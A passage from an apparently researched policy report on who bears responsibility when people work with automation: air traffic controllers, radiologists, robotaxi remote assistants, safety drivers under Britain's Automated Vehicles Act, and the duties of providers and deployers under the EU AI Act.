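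- A controller follows plausible advice because there is no time to check it. This is an honest mistake, even if the advice turns out to be wrong.
- A controller rejects advice because it conflicts with the radar picture. This is also honest, even if the radar picture was misleading.
- A controller switches off a compulsory alert because it is annoying. This is a wilful violation.
- A controller has the time and training to check the advice but approves everything without looking. This may be gross negligence.

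The last case is the hardest because experiments on automation bias suggest that even conscientious people check less when they have a reliable aid. If most of the controller's colleagues do the same, the cause is probably the design of the job, and punishing one person will not fix it. IFATCA wants to redefine just culture for AI, as do Baumgartner and Malakis. The existing definition may still work for many cases if investigators first establish what the employer taught its staff and how much time they had.

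Judges and prosecutors also have to be persuaded. EUROCONTROL brings members of the judiciary and aviation professionals together every two years, and in September 2025 they met in Ljubljana to discuss justice and automation. According to EUROCONTROL's *Human Factors Newsletter* (2025), participants heard that the law changes much more slowly than the technology, and that prosecutors and courts have little freedom in how they apply the law. A prosecutor who supports just culture may therefore still have to bring charges. Participants also identified groups that were often missing, including senior leaders and policymakers. This is a serious gap, because senior leaders decide which systems to buy and how many staff to employ. In May 2026, IFATCA (2026) still described just culture in mixed teams of people and AI as an open question.

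### What EASA's proposal would require

In November 2025, EASA published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, that would apply the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. Unmanned Airspace, a trade publication, reports that the proposal covers AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them. The proposal sets out a general framework, and EASA planned a second proposal to write that framework into the rules for each part of aviation.

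EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September what its approach would require. Applicants would need evidence that a system works safely in the conditions it is meant for, including evidence about the quality of its data, and would have to monitor the system after it enters service. Users would need enough information to understand its purpose, limits and outputs. The human role would have to be clear and workable, with suitable training, alerts and ways to override the system and recover from failures.

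EASA states that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, and wants authorities to ask whether that person could realistically do their job when something goes wrong. This would improve on rules that only require an override button.

Some details could still work against controllers. Under EASA's 2024 guidance, which IFATCA discusses, systems should be able to respond sensibly when a user rejects a proposal, and to detect poor decisions by the user in urgent situations and warn them. Such a warning could prevent an accident, but if the system is wrong, the controller has to reject both its advice and its warning, and will be on record as having ignored it twice.

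The proposal does not settle who pays or who faces charges after an accident. Baumgartner, in *The future of Air Traffic Management*, calls liability perhaps the biggest "elephant in the room" and welcomes the proposal as a first approach to it. According to EASA's own summary, authorities are to ask applicants who remains responsible under advanced automation. IFATCA instead wants the law to define liability before regulators certify the tools.

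### What employers owe their staff

IFATCA addresses many of its demands to the operating organisation, here the controllers' employer. If the employer neglects these demands, controllers have to make up for what it left undone.

| What the employer should provide | What IFATCA asks for | What the controller has to do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| A good reason to buy the tool | A documented case that it solves the right problem, with its side effects and everyone's responsibilities identified | Find out what the tool is good for while handling live traffic |
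| A say in the design | Controllers help to set requirements, assess risks and validate the system | Work around a bad design, and answer for the workaround |
| Enough staff | Enough controllers for the growing traffic | Supervise more than one person can check |
| Regular practice | A refresher course at least once a year | Keep up skills that the job no longer uses |
| Safe fallback capacity | Backup systems, emergency procedures and a check that controllers can still intervene | Handle by hand traffic that was manageable only with the tool |
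| Freedom to refuse a tool | No obligation to use AI while liability is unclear | Use a tool they distrust, or risk blame for leaving it off |

Employers often consult controllers, but late. IFATCA complains that controllers tend to join a project only when the system reaches the simulator or final validation. By then, the employer has already decided what the tool is for and whether to buy one. The federation wants controllers to be able to ask earlier whether the tool is meant to improve safety, handle more traffic or do both.

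A management decision to understaff can lead a controller to make a mistake, as it did at Skyguide before the Überlingen collision. Understaffing also makes training harder, because a controller in a simulator is not handling traffic. IFATCA argues that if an employer provides too little training and controllers' skills fade, the employer should reduce traffic after a system failure to what they can still manage, which makes the employer bear the consequences of the missing training.

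The demand for fallback capacity raises the most difficult trade-off. Suppose a controller can safely handle 15 aircraft alone and 20 with a new tool. If the tool fails when there are 20 aircraft in the sector, the controller has five more than they can safely handle. Limiting the sector to 15 at all times would be safe, but would remove the extra capacity that may have been the reason for buying the tool. A higher limit is reasonable if a backup takes over at once, or if another controller can help before conflicts develop. If the employer has arranged neither, a controller with more than 15 aircraft cannot meet the policy that controllers should "always have the capacity" to cope.

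A right to refuse a tool can also leave controllers open to blame. The EUROCONTROL paper discusses an assistant that tower controllers could turn on when busy. If they left it off and an accident followed, investigators would ask whether it could have helped. The court in *Klein v. United States* reasoned this way about an unused autopilot. IFATCA's own policy is that nobody should deactivate safety tools, so the right to refuse could hardly extend to the short-term conflict alert. Controllers would be better protected if the employer, after consulting them, decided when each tool had to be on and treated objections as safety reports.

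### The case for more automation

Employers and developers have good reasons to want more automation. COCESNA's *Current Practices and Artificial Intelligence Enhancements*, presented for the members of Central America's air navigation organisation, argues that AI can improve safety, efficiency and service quality. EASA points out that some AI applications reduce risks in ways that conventional methods cannot. Controllers are also in short supply, and IFATCA itself cites a 2018 airline industry forecast that passenger numbers would double by 2037. If traffic grows faster than employers can train staff, rejecting useful tools would mean more delays or more fatigue among controllers.

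Some people in the industry are impatient with the debate. Baumgartner quotes a representative who had left the sector and complained that it was still discussing the role of humans fifteen years later. Baumgartner also describes a view that a small group of highly specialised controllers has too much power and can, in rare cases, "blackmail" the system. Baumgartner replies that controllers deal with changes almost every week, but that new tools have seldom delivered what was promised. The industry has also never decided whether future controllers will make decisions, supervise machines or disappear.

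The EUROCONTROL paper cites electronic flight strips, which replaced the paper slips that controllers used to track aircraft. They met some resistance but made air traffic control more efficient. They also reduced the need for the assistants who had handled flight data, so staff had reason to fear for their jobs.

The paper's most encouraging example needed both people and software. Researchers tried to use machine learning to find the causes of recurring safety incidents at an airport, but there were too few incidents for it to find a pattern. The airport's staff hadn't found one on their own either, but they soon did when the researchers showed them the data.

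### Doctors who expect to remain responsible

Doctors face a similar dilemma, but many assume that they will remain responsible. In a survey of 675 members of the European Society of Radiology, published in 2019 as *Impact of artificial intelligence on radiology*, 41 per cent expected the radiologist to be legally responsible if an AI system led to a bad outcome, and another 41 per cent favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer, according to Parikh and Lexa's *Radiologist burnout* (2026). *Impact of AI on radiology* (Zanardo, Visser and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the society's members again, so the older figures are not a guide to radiologists' current views. Neither survey could show how courts would assign responsibility.

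In *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, a 2026 Romanian survey, respondents could name several parties as responsible for a wrong diagnosis made with AI. Of the respondents, 77.4 per cent named the clinician, 49.5 per cent the developer and only 28.3 per cent the healthcare institution, even though the institution may have chosen the software, trained the staff and set the length of appointments.

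Interviews help explain these answers. One participant in *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, a study of cancer care, said that an error is "always on the radiologist, not on the AI", because radiologists are supposed to check its output. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, physicians accepted responsibility but noted that they do not control how the systems are designed or operate. One wanted developers to share responsibility but thought this unlikely. Patients in the same study insisted that a physician must stand behind every decision.

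*A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives* found that most developers and health professionals preferred shared responsibility. The patients mainly wanted to know who would help them if a prediction was wrong or caused them distress. A hospital can name a contact for this in advance, whatever a court later decides about fault.

The evidence on doctors' legal expectations is thin and inconsistent. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a literature review, found that only 3 per cent of the studies it covered mentioned malpractice. Some German physicians expected AI to protect them from claims, for example by improving their records. But *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* warns that once a tool becomes part of standard care, doctors may be liable for ignoring it.

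Disagreeing with AI already creates extra work for some radiologists. Parikh and Lexa report that some hospitals permanently store the AI's findings with the patient's images, and that some radiologists now write an explanation whenever they reject a false alarm. The explanation protects the radiologist but takes time to write, and none is needed when the radiologist agrees with the AI. A hospital that wants independent judgement should allow for this time when it sets workloads.

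It is unclear whether AI reduces those workloads. Parikh and Lexa discuss a review of 48 studies of AI in medical imaging. About two thirds of the studies that measured time found that AI saved time, but the reviewers found no significant effect when they combined comparable studies. More than half of the 48 studies had a declared or possible conflict of interest.

Two surveys in China also had conflicting results on burnout. In one, which covered 6,726 radiologists, burnout was slightly more common among those who used AI (40.9 per cent) than among those who did not (38.6 per cent). In the other, radiologists who had used AI for longer had less burnout. Both surveys compared different people at one point in time, so neither can show that AI caused the difference. Radiologists who burn out may also stop using AI or leave their jobs.

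### Remote assistants for robotaxis

Robotaxis have no driver on board, but remote assistants in distant offices help them when they get stuck. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about these assistants. His report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), explains that they answer queries from the car, approve its plans or offer guidance, but generally do not steer or brake. The exception is Tesla, whose assistants can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour.

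Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) stresses that the company's software can reject a remote assistant's advice. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo also told Senator Markey its staff had never moved a car remotely on American roads. Some staff could make a stopped car creep forward at 2 miles an hour, but had done so only in training.

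All seven companies told Markey their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Yet US investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. Markey's office suggests the assistant may not have had an American driving licence or may have seen outdated images, but it has no evidence of either. The case shows that an assistant who never touches the controls can contribute to a dangerous mistake. The company had far more control than the assistant, because it designed the question, the software that acted on the answer and the check that failed to stop the car.

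Markey's report criticises Waymo for employing half of its assistants abroad, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Information takes about 250 milliseconds to travel between a car and the overseas assistants, compared with 150 for those in the United States. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels about 1.3 metres in the extra tenth of a second. The extra delay matters little if the car has stopped to ask for help, but could matter if it is still moving. No federal standard sets an acceptable delay.

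Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. To keep 70 on duty around the clock, it would need about 294 assistants each working 40 hours a week, or one for every ten cars. In *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*, Wong cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that each member of the remote staff now supports six vehicles and will support 26 by 2035. The ratios may differ partly because a count can cover everyone employed or only those on duty.

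Fewer workers per car may be safe if the cars need less help. Sun Jian, who works for the Chinese company Pony.ai, told Wong that its cars now drive around obstacles that used to require assistance. How much time assistants have to think depends on how many requests they get, but all seven American companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff intervene, so nobody outside the companies can judge whether they employ enough people.

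Staff at Pony.ai describe a demanding job. New assistants train for about a month and then typically spend six months under an experienced colleague. Yu Fei, one of the assistants, spent several hours checking stopped cars and calling passengers during a hailstorm in Beijing. Yu said of starting to work alone, "You were truly responsible for the vehicle." The company says the software remains responsible for controlling the car, but its staff may not feel that way. These accounts come from current employees, several of whom had been promoted, so people who found the job unbearable are probably not represented.

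Markey's report does not cover pay, shifts or breaks. The closest evidence comes from people who drive cars remotely, which is harder than advising the cars. Hardin, Salvini and colleagues surveyed 16 professional remote drivers from five companies and interviewed four for *How Well Do Drivers Adapt to Remote Operation?*. Eleven of the 16 found the work more stressful than sitting in the car as a safety driver, and none found it less stressful. Most took a break of 10 to 15 minutes every hour. They liked some parts of the job, such as being safe from threatening passengers and being able to hand over to a colleague without finding a place to park.

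Remote drivers said in interviews that long sessions caused headaches, eye strain and back pain, and one felt physically exhausted after six or seven hours, even with breaks. Another worried about going to jail in the United States if a technical failure made the car hit someone. The driver may have been wrong about the law, but the fear was part of the stress. The interviews also produced a proposal for a law requiring companies to record their remote drivers' hours, so that nobody is overworked or tempted to work dangerously long hours for extra pay.

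## Road laws that move responsibility from the driver to a company

Traffic law gives the driver most of its duties, such as keeping a proper lookout and stopping at red lights. When software drives, the person in the driving seat may still have those duties but be unable to perform them, or the seat may be empty. Several governments are therefore writing laws that make a company answerable for how a car drives. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* is among the most detailed, but most of it is not yet in force. London's first robotaxi service, which opened in September 2026, runs under older rules that hold a human driver responsible.

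### Who answers under the British Act

The Act covers only cars that pass a self-driving test. The car must be able to travel safely and legally while nobody controls it or monitors it "with a view to immediate intervention". The government judges this for particular places and circumstances, so a car might pass on motorways but not in towns. The monitoring condition excludes any car that relies on a person to watch the road, even if its software does all the steering and braking. The Act applies from about level 3 upwards on the SAE scale.

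Every authorised car must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company with general responsibility for making sure the car keeps passing the test. This will probably be the carmaker or the software developer. It must be of good repute and financially sound, and a public register will show which company answers for which cars. The duty continues after the sale, so it covers dangerous software updates. The government can also require the company to share safety information and to nominate an individual, who must consent, to be responsible for doing so. A regulator with these powers is less likely to be as poorly informed as the FAA was about the 737 MAX.

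The Act calls the person in the driving seat a "user-in-charge" while the self-driving feature is on. Users-in-charge are in a position to take control but are not controlling the car, and they commit no offence through the way it drives, for example if it runs a red light.

Users-in-charge still count as drivers for other purposes, so they must be licensed and sober. They commit an offence if they turn the feature on when the car is obviously in a dangerous state, and they lose their immunity if they tamper with the car to make the feature work outside its authorised area. The Act also protects people who use the feature after the government has withdrawn its authorisation, if they could not reasonably have known. These provisions are close to the consistency rule, since each remaining duty concerns something the person has the authority and ability to do.

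A robotaxi has no user-in-charge, so a licensed operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during a journey. The self-driving entity is responsible for whether the car can drive, and one company could hold both roles. Anyone who uses a car with nobody in a position to control it will face up to two years in prison, or up to life if the car kills someone, unless the car has both an authorised feature and a licensed operator.

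If an authorised car does something that would be an offence for a human driver, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 treats this as a "traffic infraction" by the vehicle, and nobody has to prove what anyone was thinking. The government can then suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation. It can also fine a company that breaks its regulatory duties or order it to put things right. According to the law firm CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, such an order can require the company to compensate road users even for "inconvenience" or "annoyance".

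The company therefore answers mainly to a regulator and does not stand trial for dangerous driving. Other offences, such as corporate manslaughter, still apply but are much harder to prove. A bereaved family that wants a conviction may find there is no driver to charge.

### The insurer pays first

The 2024 Act gives immunity only from prosecution. The *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* governs compensation. If an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate anyone who is injured, including the person in the driving seat. The victim does not have to show that anyone was at fault. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who is liable, such as a carmaker that sold a defective car.

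This deals with the liability gap that Burton and colleagues described. The victim is paid first, and it is now an insurance company with lawyers and engineers that has to prove the software was defective. If it cannot, the developer pays nothing and the owners of such cars bear the cost through their premiums.

Victims who were partly to blame for an accident receive less compensation, and the person in charge of the car receives none if the accident was entirely due to their negligence in letting it drive itself when it should not have. An insurer can also refuse to compensate policyholders for accidents caused by their own prohibited software changes or by their failure to install an update they should have known was critical to safety.

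Two definitions limit the rule more than the exceptions do. An "automated vehicle" is one the government has put on an official list. It is "driving itself" only if nobody is controlling it and nobody needs to monitor it.

### What is in force

The British rules are taking effect in stages. The dates below come from the Acts, Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* and Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

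| Rules | Status |
|---|---|
| Insurer pays first (2018 Act, Part 1) | In force since 21 April 2021 |
| Existing offences of tampering with a car or fitting unsuitable parts now cover software | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Permits for automated passenger services | In force since 15 May 2026, without the civil sanctions |
| Limits on marketing a car as "self-driving" | From 7 January 2027 |
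| Authorisation, self-driving entities and licensed operators | Not in force |
| Immunity for users-in-charge | Not in force |

The government plans to bring the full Act into force from late 2027. It cannot authorise any car until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles, and consultation on the draft ended in September 2026. Britain therefore has no users-in-charge or authorised self-driving entities yet.

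In the meantime, companies can apply to run cars without a safety driver under a pilot scheme. Government guidance for the emergency services, *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), says that liability "may fall to the piloting organisation" if such a car crashes, but that investigators must establish this case by case. This is much vaguer than the 2024 Act, under which the responsible company will be named before the car goes on the road.

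### One crash under three sets of rules

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway while Asha reads a book in the driving seat. A van has broken down in the lane ahead. The software does not recognise the van, and the car hits it and injures the van's driver. Assume for now that the 2024 Act is fully in force and that the government has authorised the car to drive itself on motorways.

If the car never asks Asha to take over, she is the user-in-charge when it crashes, and she has not committed careless or dangerous driving. The car has probably committed a traffic infraction, so its authorisation is at risk. The insurer compensates the van's driver and may then try to recover the money from the carmaker. Asha's main difficulty is that the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires her to prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time. In practice, she needs the car's data to do this.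 The government acknowledges, in a passage quoted by the law firm Kennedys (2024), that insurers will need the same data to check whether the car was driving itself.

In the second version, the car detects a problem and issues a transition demand, a request that Asha take control within a set time, which in this example is ten seconds. The Act does not specify the number of seconds, but it requires the government to make rules ensuring that she has long enough to prepare and take over, and that the car keeps driving safely until the time runs out. The car must then alert her again and, if she still does not respond, deal with the situation safely, perhaps by stopping.

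- The car hits the van after six seconds, before Asha has taken control. She is still immune, because the time has not run out.
- Asha takes control after six seconds and the car hits the van a second later. She is now the driver. But she commits no offence if the crash results from something the car did earlier and she drove as well as anyone could reasonably expect of a careful and competent driver in that situation.
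- The car hits the van after twelve seconds, and Asha has not responded. Her immunity has ended. She regains it if the crash happened because the car failed to deal safely with her lack of response. She needs only enough evidence to raise this possibility, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

These rules are fairer to Asha than one that makes her responsible as soon as the car alerts her to take over, because some drivers need much longer than others to do so. A court deciding what was reasonable "in the circumstances" can consider that she had only just put down her book.

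The van's driver may be worse off in the second version than in the first. Once Asha has taken control or the ten seconds have run out, the insurer could argue that the car was no longer driving itself. The 2018 Act does cover accidents that a self-driving car only partly caused, which should help if the danger began before the handover. Otherwise the van's driver has to prove that someone was negligent or that the car was defective.

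In the third version, the car needs a safety driver to watch the road, and the safety driver fails to brake in time. The safety driver is not a user-in-charge, because a car that needs monitoring cannot pass the self-driving test. Under the pilot scheme's guidance, a safety driver is expected to be liable for what the car does, as any driver would be. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the driving was careless or dangerous, so a safety driver who had no chance to brake has a defence. Even so, the police would start their investigation with the safety driver.

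Asha could read her book and keep her immunity, while the safety driver, who was at work and trying to pay attention, has none. This makes legal sense, because the safety driver had a duty to watch the road and Asha did not. But Bainbridge thought people could not keep up this kind of duty for long.

### London's supervised taxis

London's service follows the third version. Uber owns and runs the cars, Ford Mustang Mach-Es, and the British company Wayve supplies the driving software, according to The Next Web's *Uber and Wayve launch London’s first robotaxi service*. Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, approved up to 15 of them for a one-year trial and licensed them as private hire vehicles, the legal category for minicabs. According to Popa's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026), a licensed driver must therefore sit behind the wheel,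 ready to intervene, and is legally responsible throughout the journey, even while the software drives.

The person supervising from behind the wheel may need to intervene. The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London’s first robotaxi service* reports that the supervisor briefly took back control at a junction near Big Ben during a demonstration two days before the launch.

To remove the driver, a company would need a permit from the national government, which can grant one only with TfL's consent. When the service opened, no company had completed the first stage of the permit process in London. Waymo had hoped to start by September 2026, but Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* now puts the company's British launch in 2027. The London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) argues that TfL should hold the licensing power itself,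 as it does for ordinary taxis.

If one of the supervised cars injures someone, the victim probably cannot use the insurer-pays-first rule. The law firm Anthony Gold writes in *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) that the safety driver's presence appears to exclude it, because the rule applies only when nobody needs to monitor the car. The firm adds that a court would consider the driver's duties and the car's operating mode as well as whether someone was in the seat. In London, the driver's duties clearly favour exclusion, since the licence depends on a driver who is ready to intervene. The rule also cannot apply, whatever the driver was doing, if the government has not listed these cars as able to drive themselves.

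The victim would then have to rely on older law. If the safety driver was looking at a phone, the claim is fairly simple because the driver was negligent and ordinary motor insurance covers it. If the software swerved and no attentive person could have corrected it, the driver was not negligent, and the victim has the much harder task of showing that Uber was at fault or that Wayve or Ford supplied something defective. Someone hit by a listed car with nobody at the wheel would not have to prove any of this. A safety driver may therefore make an injury less likely but compensation harder to get.

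The government's *Code of Practice* (2023) for trials of automated vehicles made the safety driver responsible for safe operation in both manual and automated mode, and the organisation running the trial responsible for conducting it safely. The organisation was to train its safety drivers, guard against fatigue, monitor their attention and consider using a second driver. The code was guidance, but a court could consider a failure to follow it. Uber's test programme in Arizona would have fallen well short of the code's standards. The government revised the safety-driver requirements in June 2026 to simplify and clarify them, according to GovDiff's *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019, updated 2026).

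### Germany, China and the United States

Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required driverless cars to have a technical supervisor, a person who can switch the car off remotely and approve a manoeuvre when the car cannot continue on its own. The supervisor does not have to watch every journey. The car's keeper, usually the company that runs it, must make sure someone does this job, must insure the supervisor, and is liable to victims without proof of fault.

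German and British law therefore give similar tasks to different parties. Britain's licensed operator will normally be a company, which has to organise its staff, while Germany also places statutory duties on an individual supervisor. Naming an individual makes it clear who must act when a car gets stuck, but it may also create a new moral crumple zone, especially if one supervisor looks after many cars. The keeper's insurance protects the supervisor from paying compensation, but not from prosecution.

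German law requires more of the driver of a level 3 car than the British Act does. Since 2017, German drivers have been allowed to look away from the road while the system drives, but they must take over when the system prompts them and also when it is obvious that the system can no longer cope. In the first version of the crash, a German court could ask whether Asha should have noticed the van without any warning, a duty she does not have under the British Act.

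China may go further than either country. Its proposed traffic law would make the carmaker liable for both traffic violations and crashes while a level 3 system is active (Huang, 2026, *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law*). The law was still a draft in August 2026.

California has taken a narrower step. Police there could not easily ticket a car without a driver, so since 1 July 2026 a law known as AB 1777 has let them send a notice to the manufacturer or operator when they see such a car break a traffic rule. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) considers these notices when deciding which companies may operate, according to the National Law Review. The law also requires an emergency hotline and a way for police and firefighters to speak to the company's remote staff. The ordinary law on negligence and defective products still determines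 who compensates an injured person.

No federal statute settles that either. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in February 2026, would require manufacturers to submit a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that their self-driving cars are safe. It would not create new liability rules or protect manufacturers from lawsuits. A House subcommittee approved it 12 to 11, and it was still before the full committee in May. The rival Stay in Your Lane Act, from Senators Markey and Blumenthal, focuses on safety and on limiting where such cars may operate. Either bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

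A planned United Nations regulation on automated driving systems would set safety standards but not determine who pays. Carmakers would need a safety management system, a safety case and evidence that the car is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The British Department for Transport expected the regulation to come into force in early 2027, if adopted (*Automated Vehicles*, 2026).

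### Whether naming a company makes roads safer

Supporters of these laws argue that whoever controls how a car drives should be responsible for it. A driver can only prevent crashes involving their own car, while the company that wrote the software can correct the same mistake in every car it has sold. A company that could lose its authorisation also has a strong reason to look for such mistakes before they hurt anyone.

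Events in California tested part of this argument in November 2026, when three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone. Within a week the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways until Waymo could show it had corrected the problem. Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other American markets. No regulator could change the behaviour of thousands of human drivers so quickly. But according to LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban*, Waymo had already recalled 3,900 cars in June because a software problem could lead them into closed construction zones. Although the company was already responsible and had strong reason to fix the problem, its cars drove into another zone five months later.

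Critics of the British approach object to how it treats the handover from car to driver. The 2024 Act carefully sets out who should be blamed for a crash that follows a transition demand, but assigning blame fairly does not make the handover safe. The draft safety principles don't cover handovers because they concern only whether the car can drive itself, and the Department for Transport intends to deal with handovers elsewhere in the rules. The government has therefore yet to settle how long drivers will get to take over and how a car should behave if they don't respond. An authorisation that allowed too little time would leave drivers answering for crashes they could not prevent, which the Act is meant to stop.

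A more serious weakness is that the Act does not protect drivers of level 2 cars, who remain fully responsible. Some cars give only half a second's warning before the driver must take over. A self-driving feature that did this could hardly meet the Act's requirement of enough time to take over, but it is legal at level 2 because the driver is supposed to be watching the road.

The marketing rules that start in January 2027 will help a little. Companies will not be allowed to use words such as "self-driving", "driverless" or "autonomous" to sell a car in Britain unless the government has listed or authorised the car. A separate offence covers any other advertising likely to mislead people into thinking a car can safely drive itself. These rules address the complaint in *Benavides v. Tesla* that the company misled its customer. They may also affect London's supervised taxis, which Wayve has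 presented as the country's first "autonomous" ride-hailing service. But drivers who know they must watch the road will still find it hard to do so for hours, and will still be liable when they fail.

The difference in liability between levels 2 and 3 gives carmakers a reason to stay at level 2. A company can sell much the same software, tell the driver to keep watching, and leave the driver responsible for the software's mistakes. The National Law Review reports that some carmakers have retreated from level 3 because of the liability risk. If China's draft becomes law, carmakers there could also have more reason to stay at level 2. A law meant to relieve drivers of responsibility might then leave more of them supervising the software, unless it also makes level 2 less attractive to carmakers, for example by holding the developer partly liable for designs that encourage inattention.

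Robotaxi companies, unlike makers of private cars, have a financial incentive to accept responsibility. A taxi with a paid safety driver costs about as much to run as an ordinary minicab, so the business makes sense only if the company can remove the driver, which requires it to take on the driver's responsibility. The British Act is therefore likely to work better for taxis than for private cars, whose owners supervise them without pay.

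These laws establish who must answer for a crash, but only data from actual driving can show whether fewer people are hurt. The best figures are Waymo's. The Department for Transport cites research by the company covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver, which found 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. A later analysis of 220 million miles, up to March 2026, found 82 per cent fewer crashes that caused any injury.

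These are large differences, but the department notes that they come from one company and might not carry over to Britain. The London Assembly is also unconvinced that they apply to London's more complicated streets. It heard doubts about companies' safety claims from Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when robotaxis arrived there. The later analysis uses an average driver for comparison, and that average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. The British standard is a careful and competent driver, which is harder to match.

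Even if the figures carried over, they would be evidence for Waymo's technology and not for laws like Britain's, because Waymo achieved them in a country with no national law on who is liable when a self-driving car crashes. Once the 2024 Act is fully in force, the government will have to assess every year how Britain's self-driving cars perform. These assessments should show how often the cars injure people, but not how often the same cars would have done so if the law had left the driver responsible.

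## Dividing responsibility among developers, operating organisations and regulators

British road law makes one company responsible for how each self-driving car drives. Most automated systems used in workplaces have no such company. Several firms build the system, each firm knows and controls only part of it, and an employer then uses it.

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model that can interpret many kinds of image. A supplier adapts the model to find lung tumours on chest X-rays and sells the tool to hospitals. One hospital has a portable X-ray machine for patients too ill to leave their beds. The supplier used few images from such machines when adapting the model, so on these X-rays the tool misses three tumours in ten, compared with one in ten on ordinary X-rays. It finds nothing on one patient's portable X-ray, the radiologist agrees, and doctors discover the cancer nine months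 later.

### What gets lost at each handover

| Handover | What the recipient gets | What the recipient usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model's developer to supplier | A model to adapt, with documentation | The original training images, and control over later versions of the model |
| Supplier to hospital | A working tool, instructions and average accuracy figures | Detailed test results, and the reasons for the tool's settings |
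| Hospital to radiologist | Authority to reject any result | The tool's record on each X-ray machine, and control over the workload |

An engineer at the supplier and a manager at the hospital could together have prevented the mistake. The engineer knew how few portable X-rays the supplier's team had used, and the manager knew that the hospital had a portable machine. Nobody had the job of comparing the two facts, so neither person was necessarily careless.

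Organisations can pass on the duty to catch mistakes more easily than the knowledge needed to catch them. For example, a model's developer tells the supplier to test the model for the supplier's intended use. The supplier tells the hospital that a qualified person must check every result, and the hospital gives that job to the radiologist.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act of 2024 gives each company in such a chain its own duties. It calls the supplier the "provider" because it puts the system on the market under its own name, and the hospital the "deployer" because it operates the system. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. Most diagnostic software needs such an assessment.

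The supplier's duties begin with those listed in Article 16, which Springlex's *Article 16 Obligations of providers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) reproduces. The supplier must meet the Act's technical requirements, run a quality management system, and keep documentation and logs. The technical requirements cover risk management, accuracy and training data. The training data must suit the setting where the tool is meant to work, so if the supplier sold the tool for use with portable X-ray machines, it should have trained the tool on enough images from them.

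Under Article 14, the supplier must also design the tool so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, interpret its results, and reject a result or stop the tool. The supplier can build oversight measures into the tool or specify measures for the hospital to take.

Article 14 also requires that the people in charge can stay aware of automation bias, but awareness may not help this radiologist much. Training about the bias did not help Skitka and colleagues' participants catch events that the automation failed to announce, and a tumour that the tool does not mark is such an event. The results can also be difficult to interpret. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (Aldhafeeri, 2025), a review of 38 articles, notes that tools for finding lung nodules often produce unintuitive heatmaps, which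 makes it hard for radiologists to justify their conclusions in a legal dispute.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the hospital's duties. The hospital must follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also monitor the tool, suspend its use if it has reason to think the tool is dangerous, report serious incidents and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. According to *Deployer obligations*, guidance from the Austrian regulator RTR, providers build in the means of oversight and deployers supply the people.

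This is close to the consistency rule, because competence, training and support all contribute to a person's ability. The duty also falls on the hospital, not the radiologist. But Article 26 sets no minimum time for each X-ray and explicitly preserves the hospital's freedom to organise its own resources. A hospital could appoint a well-trained radiologist with full authority to reject results, then assign so many X-rays that the radiologist has no time to look for missed tumours.

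The hospital must also make sure that any input data it controls are suitable for the tool's purpose. Because it decides which X-rays go into the tool, it is partly responsible for the problem with the portable machine. But it can only fulfil this duty if the supplier has explained which machines the tool suits.

A patient who never learns that a hospital used AI is unlikely to ask whether the tool was defective, and the hospital may not have to tell them. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, but only for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. A tool that is high-risk only because it is a medical device falls outside this rule.

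### How a hospital can become the provider

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a hospital or any other company can take over the provider's duties by rebranding a system, substantially modifying it, or repurposing it for a high-risk use, as summarised in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026). Suppose the hospital's engineers retrain the tool on local X-rays. If the supplier's original assessment did not allow for this and the change affects whether the tool meets the Act's requirements, the hospital replaces the supplier as the provider of that version. The hospital must then document and assess a system whose core it did not build.

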